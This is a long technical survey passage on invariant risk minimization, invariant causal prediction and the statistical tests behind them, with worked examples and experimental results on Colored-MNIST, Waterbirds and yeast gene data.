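The theorem is relevant to IRMv1 because minimizing the IRMv1 objective can produce classifiers with large margins. Wald and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on separable data with exponentially decaying losses, such as the logistic loss. They add a small penalty on the size of the coefficients and show that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, any direction the minimizer approaches has the largest possible margin.

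With the logistic loss, the training loss approaches zero as the coefficients grow but never reaches it, so interpolating classifiers still differ slightly in their penalties. The example closest to the decision boundary dominates the slope. Suppose one classifier gives its closest example a score of 20, and another with coefficients of the same size but half the margin gives its closest example a score of 10. The terms in the slope for these examples are then about 0.00000004 and 0.00045, so the penalty strongly favors the first classifier for a reason unrelated to invariance.

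The proof applies to the minimizer, but gradient descent might not reach it because the objective is not convex. In the simulations, though, both REx and IRMv1 without the extra penalty came very close to the maximum-margin classifier. In high dimensions, that classifier gives nearly equal weight to every example, as in the first row of the table.

### Imposing invariance on held-out data

The *two-stage algorithm* avoids the problem by enforcing invariance only after reducing the model to two adjustable numbers. It splits each environment's data in half and proceeds as follows.

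1. On one half, it fits a separate classifier for each environment. Here u₁ and u₂ are simply the averages of y·x in each environment.
2. On the other half, it chooses v₁ and v₂ in the combined classifier v₁u₁ + v₂u₂. It maximizes the average of y times the score, subject to two conditions: the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| is 1, and the examples with y = +1 have the same average score in both environments.

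In fairness research, the equal-score condition is called *equal opportunity* and means that qualified members of two groups receive similar scores on average. With unlimited data it becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which removes the spurious signal. In a finite sample it is a single linear equation in two unknowns, so it always has a non-zero solution. Sampling error moves that solution but cannot eliminate it, unlike in scalar IRM with three environments, where sampling error eliminated the non-zero solution to the exact constraints.

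If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the solution is v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1, which uses only the classifier from environment 2. If θ₂ = 0.5 instead, the solution is v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, which cancels the spurious signals and keeps half of the core signal. But this gives negative weights to the examples used to fit u₁. In high dimensions, under the proof's assumption of weak signals, the combined classifier gets those training examples wrong even though it classifies new examples from the same environment correctly, so no interpolating classifier could use this solution.

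The held-out half is essential in this model. With 800 examples in environment 1 and 100 in environment 2, the first stage uses 400 and 50 of them. If the second stage reused these examples, each example's own noise would raise its score by v₁/400 in environment 1 and v₂/50 in environment 2. With θ₂ = 0, the spurious signal that the condition is supposed to detect contributes less than v₁/900. Equalizing the scores would then give v₁ = 1 and v₂ of at most about 0.18, so the classifier would rely mainly on environment 1 and its spurious signal. The memorized noise does not appear in held-out examples, so the solution there is close to v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1.

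This algorithm's finite-sample guarantee requires both signals to be strong enough to measure. In its simpler version, the values of θ must also differ by more than 0.1. For a given core signal and the proof's choice of σ² = 1/d, a higher dimension makes the guarantee easier to obtain because the noise in each direction shrinks.

### Simulation and bird photographs

In the simulation, Wald and colleagues increased the dimension while adjusting the noise, and repeated each setting with 15 random seeds. They compared ERM, IRMv1, REx, three other methods for handling several environments, and the two-stage algorithm with the REx penalty in its second stage. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew past about 100, they began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage disappeared, and IRMv1 became almost identical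 to ERM. Only the two-stage algorithm avoided this perfect fit, and it stayed robust.

Their second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into 512 features, and a random transformation expanded or reduced these to between 50 and 2,500. A linear classifier could fit all 4,795 training images once it had about 1,000 features.

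The penalty in this case targeted the gap between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds the classifier missed. Adding the penalty to ordinary training narrowed the gap on test images below 1,000 features but had no effect from about 1,000 features on. In the two-stage version, adding the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

That gain is modest, since about four-fifths of the gap remained. It also does not show whether held-out data helps, because Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both stages to avoid estimating the gap from even fewer images. The improvement must have come from fitting only two numbers in the second stage, or from training a separate classifier for each background.

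### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers linear classifiers, and its proof chooses the signal strengths and the dimension so that interpolation fails. Wald and colleagues expect a similar result for nonlinear models but do not prove one. The theorem also applies to classifiers that fit the training data with a margin, not to every classifier with zero training error.

The result depends heavily on how the spurious signal differs between environments. Suppose the two environments have equal sizes and opposite spurious signals, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. The plain average of all the examples then cancels the spurious signal and still fits the training data perfectly, so perfect fit and invariance don't conflict. The theorem excludes this case because, for equal sample sizes, it requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, so the spurious signal must be nearly absent from environment 2 or point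 the same way as in environment 1.

Unequal sample sizes widen the range of θ₂ that the theorem covers. It covers every θ₂ from −1 to 1 if N₂ is at most N₁²γ²/288, and the core and spurious signals can then be of similar strength. Even at the largest margin the theorem allows, this takes about 4,600 examples from environment 1 for each one from environment 2. At that margin, with 800 and 100 examples, the theorem covers only θ₂ above about −0.04. Its constants are probably much too conservative, since the rough weight calculation above suggests a limit nearer −0.7 for the same margin and sample sizes.

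### Later work on held-out data and model size

Practitioners already use a simpler two-stage method called *last-layer retraining*. They train a whole network with ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted to held-out data. Earlier studies reported that this improved accuracy on the group of examples where the model was least accurate, such as waterbirds on land, even when that group was as rare in the held-out data as in the training data. This seemed to suggest that fresh data alone could reduce reliance on spurious features.

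Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested that idea on two image datasets, including Waterbirds, and two text datasets. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced. Without any rebalancing, any improvement over ERM was within the variation between runs on all four datasets. They attribute the gains of earlier methods to indirect rebalancing of the groups, such as giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

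This narrows the case for held-out data but does not contradict *Malign Overfitting*. The second stage of that paper's algorithm uses environment labels to impose an explicit invariance condition, whereas plain last-layer retraining repeats ERM on fewer parameters. Held-out examples make an invariance condition measurable, but the learner still has to impose the condition or rebalance the data. Both methods also assume that the first stage has learned the core features, an assumption that Hill and colleagues say lacks substantial theoretical justification.

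The same experiments give little support for predicting failures in real networks from the margin. The correlation between a group's smallest margin in the held-out data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53 across the four datasets. Hill and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions on the data, the maximum-margin classifier approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy as the number of examples grows. This does not conflict with the interpolation theorem, which fixes the number of examples and makes the dimension large.

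Extra parameters can be necessary for another kind of robustness, which is how far an input can move before a classifier changes its answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove that when no available classifier is perfect on the population, a model that interpolates n examples with only about n parameters must have a decision boundary close to its inputs on average. A large average distance requires on the order of n·d parameters, where d is the input dimension. The theorem assumes that test data come from the training distribution, so it does not cover a spurious signal that reverses in a new environment. A large interpolating model may therefore tolerate small changes to a photograph and still depend on the background.

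## Statistical tests of invariance and their errors

IRMv1, EILLS and FAIR all penalize measured violations of invariance, and the user must choose how heavily. With a hypothesis test, the user instead chooses an error rate, and the test rejects invariance only if the measured violation is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce. The test's *level* is the chance of rejecting a hypothesis that is true, usually limited to 5%, and its *power* is the chance of rejecting one that is false. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) relies on such tests, and its main guarantee depends only on their level.

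### How ICP works

For p input variables and a level α, the method of Peters and colleagues has three steps.

1. For each of the 2ᵖ sets of variables, including the empty set, test whether the outcome Y has the same distribution in every environment once the variables in the set are known.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Output the variables that belong to all the sets kept.

If the test keeps {X₁, X₂}, {X₁, X₃} and {X₁, X₂, X₃}, for example, ICP outputs X₁ alone.

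Let S\* be the set of direct causes of Y, and suppose that the environments do not act directly on Y and that no hidden variable influences both Y and the inputs. S\* is then invariant, so a test with level α keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When S\* is kept, the intersection of all the kept sets contains only variables in S\*. ICP outputs this intersection, so every variable in its output is a direct cause of Y with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee relies only on the test of S\*, so ICP needs no correction for the other 2ᵖ − 1 tests, although running them all is slow when p is large.

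For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to all environments except one, predicts the outcomes in the remaining environment and checks whether the errors are larger than normally distributed noise would produce. The second is faster but approximate. It fits one regression to all the data, then compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the rest.

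### Low power and empty outputs

The guarantee holds even for a test that never rejects anything. Such a test accepts every set, including the empty one, so ICP selects no variables and cannot select a wrong one. Bühlmann points out that the theorem does not cover power, which depends on the environments, the sample size and the test.

The two-bit model shows how much data a test needs. Testing whether the color X₂ is invariant on its own means comparing its disagreement rates, β₁ and β₂, in two environments. For a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of examples needed per environment is about

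n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²·[β₁(1 − β₁) + β₂(1 − β₂)]/(β₁ − β₂)².

This gives about 200 examples for rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but about 3,800 for 0.1 and 0.12.

| Examples per environment | Power, β = 0.1 and 0.2 | Power, β = 0.1 and 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 6% |
| 200 | 81% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 30% |
| 3,800 | over 99% | 80% |

With 50 examples per environment, the test accepts the color as invariant about 70% of the time even when its error rate doubles. Larger sets of inputs need more data because they divide the sample into more groups. A test that compares the outcome separately at each input value needs about 240 examples per environment for the color alone and about 340 for both bits.

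In the two-bit model, however, ICP would output nothing even with unlimited data. Y is +1 half the time in every environment, so the empty set is invariant, and intersecting it with the other invariant sets leaves nothing. To find the digit X₁, ICP needs environments that also change how often Y is +1. Suppose X₁ causes Y, Y differs from X₁ 25% of the time, and X₁ is +1 in 50% of examples in the first environment and 80% in the second. Y is then +1 in 50% and 65% of examples. With 50 examples per environment, the test rejects the empty set in only about a third of samples, so ICP outputs nothing in at least two thirds of them. Rejecting the empty set in 80% of samples takes about 170 examples per environment, and ICP must also reject the set {X₂} before it can output X₁.

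Exact IRM constraints make the opposite error. They allow no measured difference, so they exclude the truly invariant predictor. A test at level 5% keeps the invariant predictor in 95% of samples, but in small samples it also keeps many non-invariant ones. ICP reports only the variables shared by all accepted sets, so wrongly accepted sets can remove variables from its output but can't add false ones. Using a single accepted set for prediction loses this protection, since that set may well contain the color.

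A test's tolerance also shrinks as the sample grows, roughly as 1/√n, whereas the user has to choose IRM's slack. Deciding whether to use a whole variable also takes far less data than solving the exact constraints. With a gap of 0.1 in β, solving them accurately took about 60,000 examples per environment, but a test detects the color's instability with about 200 per environment. Once the color is dropped, the same 400 examples estimate the digit's coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04.

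An empty output can also mean that the test rejected every set. According to Bühlmann, this can happen in large samples when the environments act directly on Y, or when the test assumes a linear model and the true relation is strongly nonlinear. A user who sees an empty output should therefore check whether the test kept too many sets or none.

ICP was very conservative on yeast data covering the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. It treated the two kinds of sample as two environments and found only eight cause-and-effect pairs. Held-out deletions confirmed six of the eight as strong effects.

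Low power does more damage in other methods of causal discovery than in ICP, which treats a test's failure to find dependence as a lack of evidence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) reviews algorithms that start with every pair of variables connected and remove a connection when a test fails to find dependence. In these algorithms, a test with low power removes true connections, which can lead to wrong causal directions elsewhere in the graph.

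### No test works for every distribution

ICP's guarantee requires a test whose actual level is α. The test's null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning that the environment label gives no further information about Y once the variables in S are known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no useful test of this hypothesis can be valid for all distributions when the variables in S are continuous. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every conditionally independent distribution that has a density, it does the same under every dependent one. This holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. The theorem also covers comparing a conditional distribution between two environments, which is what ICP does.

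An example adapted from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose patients in hospital B recover more often than patients in hospital A with the same blood pressure, so blood pressure alone is not an invariant set. Now suppose hospitals C and D have the same recovery rates as A and B respectively, but the thirtieth decimal place of blood pressure is always even in C and always odd in D. Blood pressure then determines the hospital, and the set is invariant because no patient in C has exactly the same blood pressure as a patient in D.

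A test that does not use the thirtieth decimal place cannot distinguish data from the two pairs of hospitals. If it rejects invariance in at most 5% of samples from the second pair, it also rejects it in at most 5% of samples from the first. A test could use the thirtieth decimal place, but the difference could be hidden in a later digit. Shah and Peters show that for every test and every violation of invariance, the difference can be hidden where the test will miss it.

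Many practical tests have only *pointwise asymptotic level* α, meaning that for each invariant distribution separately, the false rejection rate eventually falls to α or below as the sample grows. The sample size needed can differ between distributions and can be arbitrarily large. The familiar t-test for a zero mean has this property and eventually detects any non-zero mean, but no test of the mean can control its error uniformly over all distributions with finite variance.

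It was unclear whether conditional independence allowed a similar compromise, and two published arguments that it did contained errors. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) showed that it does not. For any test with pointwise level α and any positive margin, however small, there is a dependent distribution for which the test's power stays below α plus that margin, even as the sample size goes to infinity.

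The weaker promise does allow some power, though. Sutherland constructs a test from an estimate of Δ, a measure of dependence between 0 and 1, whose power approaches

α + (1 − α)·min{1, Δ/δ},

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the limiting power is 100% for Δ of at least 0.1 but only 24% for Δ = 0.02. Letting δ shrink to zero as the sample grows would make the test detect every violation eventually. But the theorem implies that the test would then reject some invariant distribution with probability close to 1 at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

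ICP's 5% error rate applies to one analysis at a fixed sample size, and repeated testing raises it. If a researcher repeats an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once is about 14%. Sequential tests based on *e-values* avoid this. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If each new batch gives an e-value that also meets this condition given the earlier batches, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 when the hypothesis is true. A test that rejects when the product exceeds 20 therefore has valid level at every sample size, so Shah and Peters's theorem applies to it, and it needs the same kinds of additional assumptions.

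### Assumptions that restore useful tests

The problem is easiest to avoid when the variables are discrete. In the two-bit model, a test can split the data by the value of X₂ and compare the environments within each group. Sutherland proves that tests of this kind can have valid level at every sample size and still detect every violation given enough data.

For continuous variables, one option is to assume that the distribution of the outcome and environment changes smoothly with the inputs, which rules out information hidden in distant decimal places. Another is the *model-X* assumption, which here means knowing the probability that an example comes from each environment given its inputs. Researchers would know this if they had assigned patients to hospitals by a known random rule, but not if they had collected existing hospital records. Linear ICP instead assumes a linear relation with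 normally distributed noise.

Shah and Peters' *generalised covariance measure* (GCM) uses one regression to predict the outcome from the inputs and another to predict the environment label from the same inputs, then tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows. These errors are measured against the true conditional averages, so they exclude the noise in individual outcomes. With 10,000 examples and two equally accurate regressions, each mean squared error should be well below 0.01.

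The GCM averages the residual covariance over all inputs, so positive and negative differences can cancel. This happens with the color, X₂, in the two-bit model. The average outcome in the two environments is 0.8 and 0.6 when X₂ = +1, and −0.8 and −0.6 when X₂ = −1. The differences are equal and opposite, so the GCM has no power against this violation at any sample size. Weighted versions can detect it by giving the two groups different weights.

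### Tests for nonlinear models

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, compared six kinds of test for use in ICP.

| Test | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual distribution | Residuals of one pooled model across environments | Can miss opposite changes in slope; assumes constant noise |
| Target prediction | Predictions of Y with and without the environment label | Misses changes in noise variance |
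| Environment prediction | Predictions of the environment with and without Y | Needs two near-optimal models |
| Conditional quantiles | How often outcomes exceed quantiles fitted to pooled data | Misses carefully balanced changes in noise |
| Residual prediction | Whether inputs and environment still predict the residuals | Needs a suitable family of functions |
| Kernel | Dependence left after flexible regressions | Sensitive to regression error |

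A simple example shows the first weakness in the table. Let Y equal 2X plus noise in one environment and −X plus the same noise in another, with X distributed symmetrically around zero. A pooled regression has slope 0.5, which leaves residuals of 1.5X plus noise and −1.5X plus noise. These have identical distributions, so the test accepts X as invariant although its effect has changed sign. In the published example, the amount of noise differs between environments, which would make the residual variances differ. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with X within each environment would reveal the problem.

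In simulations with six variables, Heinze-Deml and colleagues took each variable in turn as the target. With all six kinds of test, ICP included a false cause in slightly under 5% of runs. They measured how much ICP found by the Jaccard similarity between its output and the true set of causes, which is the number of variables in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged about 0.4. But two of the six targets had no causes, and for these an empty output scores 1. A method that always returned an empty set would therefore average 0.33, so most of ICP's score came from correctly returning no variables for those two targets. The similarity was about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three.

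The low rate of false causes does not prove that the tests had the right level. If a test wrongly rejects the true set, ICP may still output nothing because the test rejects all the other sets too, or because the remaining sets have no variable in common. Heinze-Deml and colleagues saw a sign of such false rejections when increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 made the results for one target worse. They attribute this to small biases in the fitted regressions becoming statistically significant.

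Their real example used national data on fertility, with continents as environments and nine possible causes. At a level of 10%, the test kept three sets:

- mortality of children under five
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per person.

The accepted sets have no variable in common, so ICP outputs nothing. But each contains at least one of the two mortality rates, which are highly correlated and can substitute for each other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report *defining sets*, which are the smallest possible sets that share at least one variable with every accepted set. One of these contains just the two mortality rates. The true set of causes is accepted with a probability of at least 90%, and if it is, at least one of the two rates is a cause.

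The accepted sets are also useful for prediction if the prediction intervals account for all of them. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted the change in fertility between 1973 and 2008 for each country on that continent. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true change.

| Intended coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
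| Random forest using all variables | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |

ICP's intervals were typically much wider because each combined the intervals from every accepted model. The test covered only six continents, and countries on the same continent are not independent, so it is limited evidence about how well ICP would do in other new environments.

### Why tests reject true invariances

The hardness theorem relies on artificial distributions, and He and colleagues argue that it does not explain why conditional independence tests so often fail in practice. They studied the *kernel-based conditional independence test* (KCI), which resembles the GCM but can detect many more kinds of dependence. They show that if the true conditional averages are known, KCI can have valid level at every sample size and still detect any violation given enough data. The difficulty comes from having to estimate those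 averages.

Regression errors can make the GCM reject a true hypothesis too often. Suppose the hypothesis is true and the residual noise has variance 1, but both regressions are off by 0.1 in the same direction. The errors add 0.01 to the average product of the residuals. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of that average is also about 0.01, and the false rejection rate of a 5% test rises to about 17%. With 90,000 examples and the same regressions, the rate is about 85%. More test data makes the problem worse unless the regressions improve quickly enough. This is consistent with the decline that Heinze-Deml and colleagues saw between 2,000 and 5,000 examples.

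Fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve this, because two regressions can both smooth over the same bend in the data even if neither was fitted to the test examples. In simulations by He and colleagues, KCI's false rejection rate was 21% when the regressions and the possible dependence involved the same input coordinates, and 10% when they involved different ones.

KCI also needs a length scale, which determines how close two inputs must be for the test to combine their evidence. A very long scale lets positive and negative dependence cancel, as in the GCM, while a very short one leaves too little data in each region. He and colleagues tried choosing the scale that maximized the estimated power. This helped the test detect real dependence, but when the regressions had little training data, the method tended to select the scale at which regression errors looked most like dependence.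 With 1,000 training examples instead of 200, the false rejection rate stayed under control at every scale they tried.

Combining poorly calibrated tests can increase their error. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reports that a baseline kernel test rejected true hypotheses more than 5% of the time, and that combining its p-values by Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms, sometimes amplified the error. ICP is less exposed to this problem because its guarantee depends on a single test, but that test must still have the right level for the true set of causes.

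### Finding more causes with invariant ancestry search

Better tests cannot always prevent an empty output. Suppose the environment changes X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and X₂ affects Y. Y is then independent of the environment given either variable, so {X₁}, {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} are all invariant. The first two have no variable in common, so ICP outputs the empty set even with unlimited data.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) replaces the intersection with a union. An invariant set is *minimally invariant* if none of its proper subsets is invariant, and the paper's method, IAS, outputs every variable that belongs to at least one such set. In the example, the minimally invariant sets are {X₁} and {X₂}, so IAS outputs both variables. If we know exactly which sets are invariant, the output of IAS contains only direct or indirect causes of Y and includes every variable that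 ICP would find. If, in addition, the environments do not act directly on Y and there are no hidden variables, the output of IAS is itself an invariant set and can be used to build a predictor, whereas ICP's output need not be invariant.

Because IAS takes a union, its guarantee depends on the test's power as well as its level. Suppose X₁ is a cause of Y, the color X₂ is an effect of Y, and the test rejects the empty set, correctly accepts {X₁}, and wrongly accepts {X₂}. ICP intersects the two accepted sets and outputs nothing, while IAS takes their union and wrongly reports X₂ as a cause. The guarantee of IAS is therefore only asymptotic. The probability of a false claim is at most α in the limit, provided that the test eventually rejects every set that does not contain a minimally invariant one.

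To reduce false claims, Mogensen and colleagues test the empty set at a much stricter level, such as one in a million. If the test doesn't reject the empty set, IAS outputs nothing. It therefore gives a result only when the environments have a strong effect on Y, which is also when the other tests are likely to have enough power. IAS must also correct for multiple testing, which further lowers each test's power. In simulations with 100 observations, it usually output nothing.

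On the yeast data, IAS found 23 pairs of genes in a search limited to single-gene sets, and held-out deletions confirmed seven. ICP found eight pairs, of which six were confirmed, so IAS found one more confirmed pair and 14 more unconfirmed ones. Some of the unconfirmed pairs may be real, because a pair counted as confirmed only if deleting one gene pushed the other's activity into the extreme 1% of its normal range, and indirect effects can be too weak to do that. With a stricter test of the empty set, more than 80% of IAS's pairs were confirmed, but it found five or fewer.

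### Testing only part of invariance

Full invariance may fail even when part of it holds. Bühlmann gives the example of a linear model whose coefficients are the same in all environments but whose noise differs, and suggests testing only the coefficients. A test of the whole distribution would correctly reject invariance for the true causes, but the same regression would still give the best predictions in every environment.

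*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (November 2026) goes further and lets the relation between inputs and outcome change, as long as some effect of the outcome depends on it in the same way everywhere. Suppose a blood marker averages 3 in patients with a disease and 1 in patients without it, in every hospital. If the marker averages 2.5 among patients in a new hospital, 75% of them have the disease, because 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 2.5. The calculation needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. The method repeats it for each value of the other inputs, so it can follow changes in the disease rate that would make ordinary invariance fail. With L possible outcomes, it needs L − 1 such markers or an assumption about the form of the outcome probabilities.

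The marker's averages must also be far enough apart. An error of 0.05 in the new hospital's mean changes the estimated disease rate by 2.5 percentage points if the averages are 3 and 1, but by 25 points if they are 1.2 and 1.

To find suitable markers, the method should check that a marker's average, given the outcome and the other inputs, is the same in every training environment. It instead uses a check that takes less computation. It fits one pooled model of the marker, computes the mean residual in each environment and penalizes the absolute differences between these means. The color in the two-bit model would pass this check despite being unstable. Its average given Y is 0.8·Y in one environment and 0.6·Y in the other, and the pooled model predicts 0.7·Y. Because Y is balanced, the mean residual is zero in both environments. Also comparing the residual variances, as the faster test for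 linear ICP does, would detect the difference.

Unlike a test, the penalty does not adjust for sampling error. If a marker is truly stable and its residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the mean residuals of two environments differ by about 0.11 on average with 100 examples each, and by about 0.011 with 10,000. The penalty weight, chosen by cross-validation over the training environments, has to account for this sampling error. The paper's bound on the error in a new environment also includes a term for how much the marker's behaviour there differs from training, which the user cannot estimate without labels from the new environment.

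## Changes to the training objective and the experiments on them

The tests in the last section compare environments for a given set of variables. A neural network must also learn its features, so researchers who work with images have mostly kept a penalty like IRM's and tried to make it less sensitive to limited data. Some changes reduce the noise in the penalty, some restrict what the model can fit, and others construct artificial environments from the existing data. A method can improve on IRMv1 for reasons unrelated to sampling error, so the most informative experiments vary the number of training examples. Such experiments exist for Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and risk extrapolation (REx).

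### Bayesian IRM

IRMv1 checks invariance at a single final predictor. Lin and colleagues replace it with a *posterior distribution*, a range of plausible final predictors weighted by how well each fits the data. Let q be the posterior from the pooled data and qₑ the posterior from environment e alone. Written with losses, Bayesian IRM (BIRM) minimizes over φ

Σₑ { E_q[Lₑ(w∘φ)] + λ·(E_q[Lₑ(w∘φ)] − E_qₑ[Lₑ(w∘φ)]) },

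where E_q and E_qₑ average over final predictors w drawn from q and qₑ. The penalty is the improvement an environment would gain from using its own posterior instead of the shared one.

A simple case shows how this can deal with sampling error. Suppose w is a single number, the outcome equals w·φ plus normally distributed noise of variance τ², and there are m environments with n examples each. If we compare only the best w for the pooled data with the best w for each environment, the average penalty for an invariant representation is (1 − 1/m)·τ²/(2n) per environment, because each environment's best w fits some of that environment's noise. But qₑ uses less data than q, so it is wider, and with a flat prior the extra width raises its average loss by exactly the same amount. The average penalty is therefore zero, as with the variance correction for squared slopes.

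The faster version of the algorithm loses this correction. It finds qₑ by taking one gradient step from the mean of q and keeping the width of q. With the square loss, the penalty is then a multiple of the squared slope, much as in IRMv1. With the logistic loss, averaging over w still prevents the model from removing the penalty by memorizing the labels. A memorized example with a score of 10 has a slope of about 0.0005 at w = 1. If w varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average slope is about 0.3, because some draws of w are near zero or negative.

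Lin and colleagues varied the size of the Colored-MNIST training set from 50,000 images to 5,000. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with a network trained without color as the reference.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | BIRM | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
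| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

BIRM outperforms IRMv1 by 2.5 points with the full dataset and by about 34 points with 5,000 images, as we would expect from a method that reduces sensitivity to small samples. Ordinary regularization did not produce the same gain. At 10,000 images, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and early stopping raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to at most 50.7%.

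A second experiment used a linear regression with only four inputs, two stable and two spurious. As the sample shrank from 5,000 to 500 examples, the test error rose from 2.15 to 13.75 for IRMv1 but only from 1.82 to 3.86 for BIRM. The best possible error was about 1. A model with four coefficients cannot memorize 500 examples, so the rise in error cannot come from memorization, which Lin and colleagues present as the main cause of IRM's failures. Noise in the penalty is a more likely cause.

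Later comparisons on full-sized datasets found much smaller gains. Yoshida and Slavakis measured accuracies of 66.5% for BIRM and 64.7% for IRMv1 on Colored-MNIST. Over four datasets, BIRM averaged 68.8% and IRMv1 68.2%. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since BIRM should help least when data are plentiful.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) returns to named variables and computes a posterior over the set of invariant features. As an illustration, suppose the color disagrees with the label in 5 of 50 examples in one environment and 10 of 50 in another. If we give equal prior odds to one shared rate and to two separate rates, with a uniform prior on each rate, the probability that the color is invariant is about 69%. With 50 of 500 and 100 of 500, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 against invariance. The posterior shows the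 uncertainty in the small sample, whereas a test that fails to reject invariance may give the impression that the color is safe to use.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argued that earlier studies had overlooked batch size. The usual Colored-MNIST experiment computes each slope from all the examples in an environment. The researchers found that small batches worked better, even when the large-batch runs used techniques designed to improve large-batch training.

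This is surprising at first, because squaring the slope of a small batch inflates the penalty. The inflation favours the zero predictor, but it may also hinder memorization. With the logistic loss, the slope of a correctly classified example peaks at about 0.28 in size at a score of 1.3, then falls towards zero as the score grows. Over a full environment, these slopes can cancel those of misclassified examples, which have the opposite sign, so a network can move its scores past 1.3 with little penalty. In a small batch they cancel less completely, so the penalty discourages the network from raising an example's score towards 1.3, which the score must pass for the example to be memorized. Small batches also make the updates more random, which can help the optimizer leave a poor solution. The finding concerns batch size, so it does not show how much IRM improves with a larger training set.

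Zhang and colleagues also objected to evaluating invariance in a single test environment and recommended testing in a varied set of environments instead. In the worked example of the two-bit model, sampling error produced a predictor that uses the color but happens to beat the invariant predictor at β = 0.9. At β = 0.1 its loss is 0.44, against the invariant predictor's 0.375, so a single test at β = 0.9 would be misleading.

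Their paper also introduced BLOC-IRM, which keeps the separate minimization for each environment that IRMv1 removes. In the comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis, BLOC-IRM beat IRMv1 on Colored-MNIST (67.2% against 64.7%) but had a lower average over the four datasets (64.2% against 68.2%).

### Sparse IRM

Sparse IRM leaves the penalty unchanged and limits the number of features the model can use. Zhou and colleagues multiply the representation by a mask M of zeros and ones:

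minimize over w, φ and M: Σₑ Lₑ(w∘(M·φ)) + λ·(invariance penalty), subject to M having at most K ones.

The algorithm learns a probability of keeping each entry, because gradient methods cannot directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones. It requires these probabilities to add up to at most K and draws random masks during training.

The limit is meant to stop the model from fitting the labels with spurious and random features alone. For a linear model with d features and two environments of n examples each, Zhou and colleagues state that the invariant features have a lower objective than any other set of at most K features, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

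n > Q₁ + Q₂·log(d/δ).

Q₁ and Q₂ are constants that depend on the data distribution. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log d. However, the theorem sets K to the true number of invariant features, which a user would not know. Zhou and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to K in practice.

Du and Banerjee (2025) describe their finite-sample analysis of sparse IRM in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* as the first correct one. This implies that they consider the original proof flawed, so it is safer to treat the formula as a guide to how the sample requirement might grow than as a guarantee.

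The experiments used 20,000 and 50,000 training images and networks with 64 to 640 units per hidden layer. The table gives test accuracy on Colored-MNIST with 50,000 training images.

| Method | 160 units | 640 units |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| ERM with the mask | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| IRMv1 | 68.5 | 60.2 |
| IRMv1, then pruning | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| ERM without color | 72.9 | 74.5 |

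The mask alone barely improves ERM, so the gain depends on combining it with the invariance penalty. Pruning after training is also less effective, because pruning a network that has already learned to use the color may remove its stable features. With 20,000 images, IRMv1 lost about 27 points between 160 and 640 units, while sparse IRM kept improving with width. The difference between the two methods was largest with the smaller training set and the widest network. This trend agrees with the theory, though two sample sizes show it only roughly.

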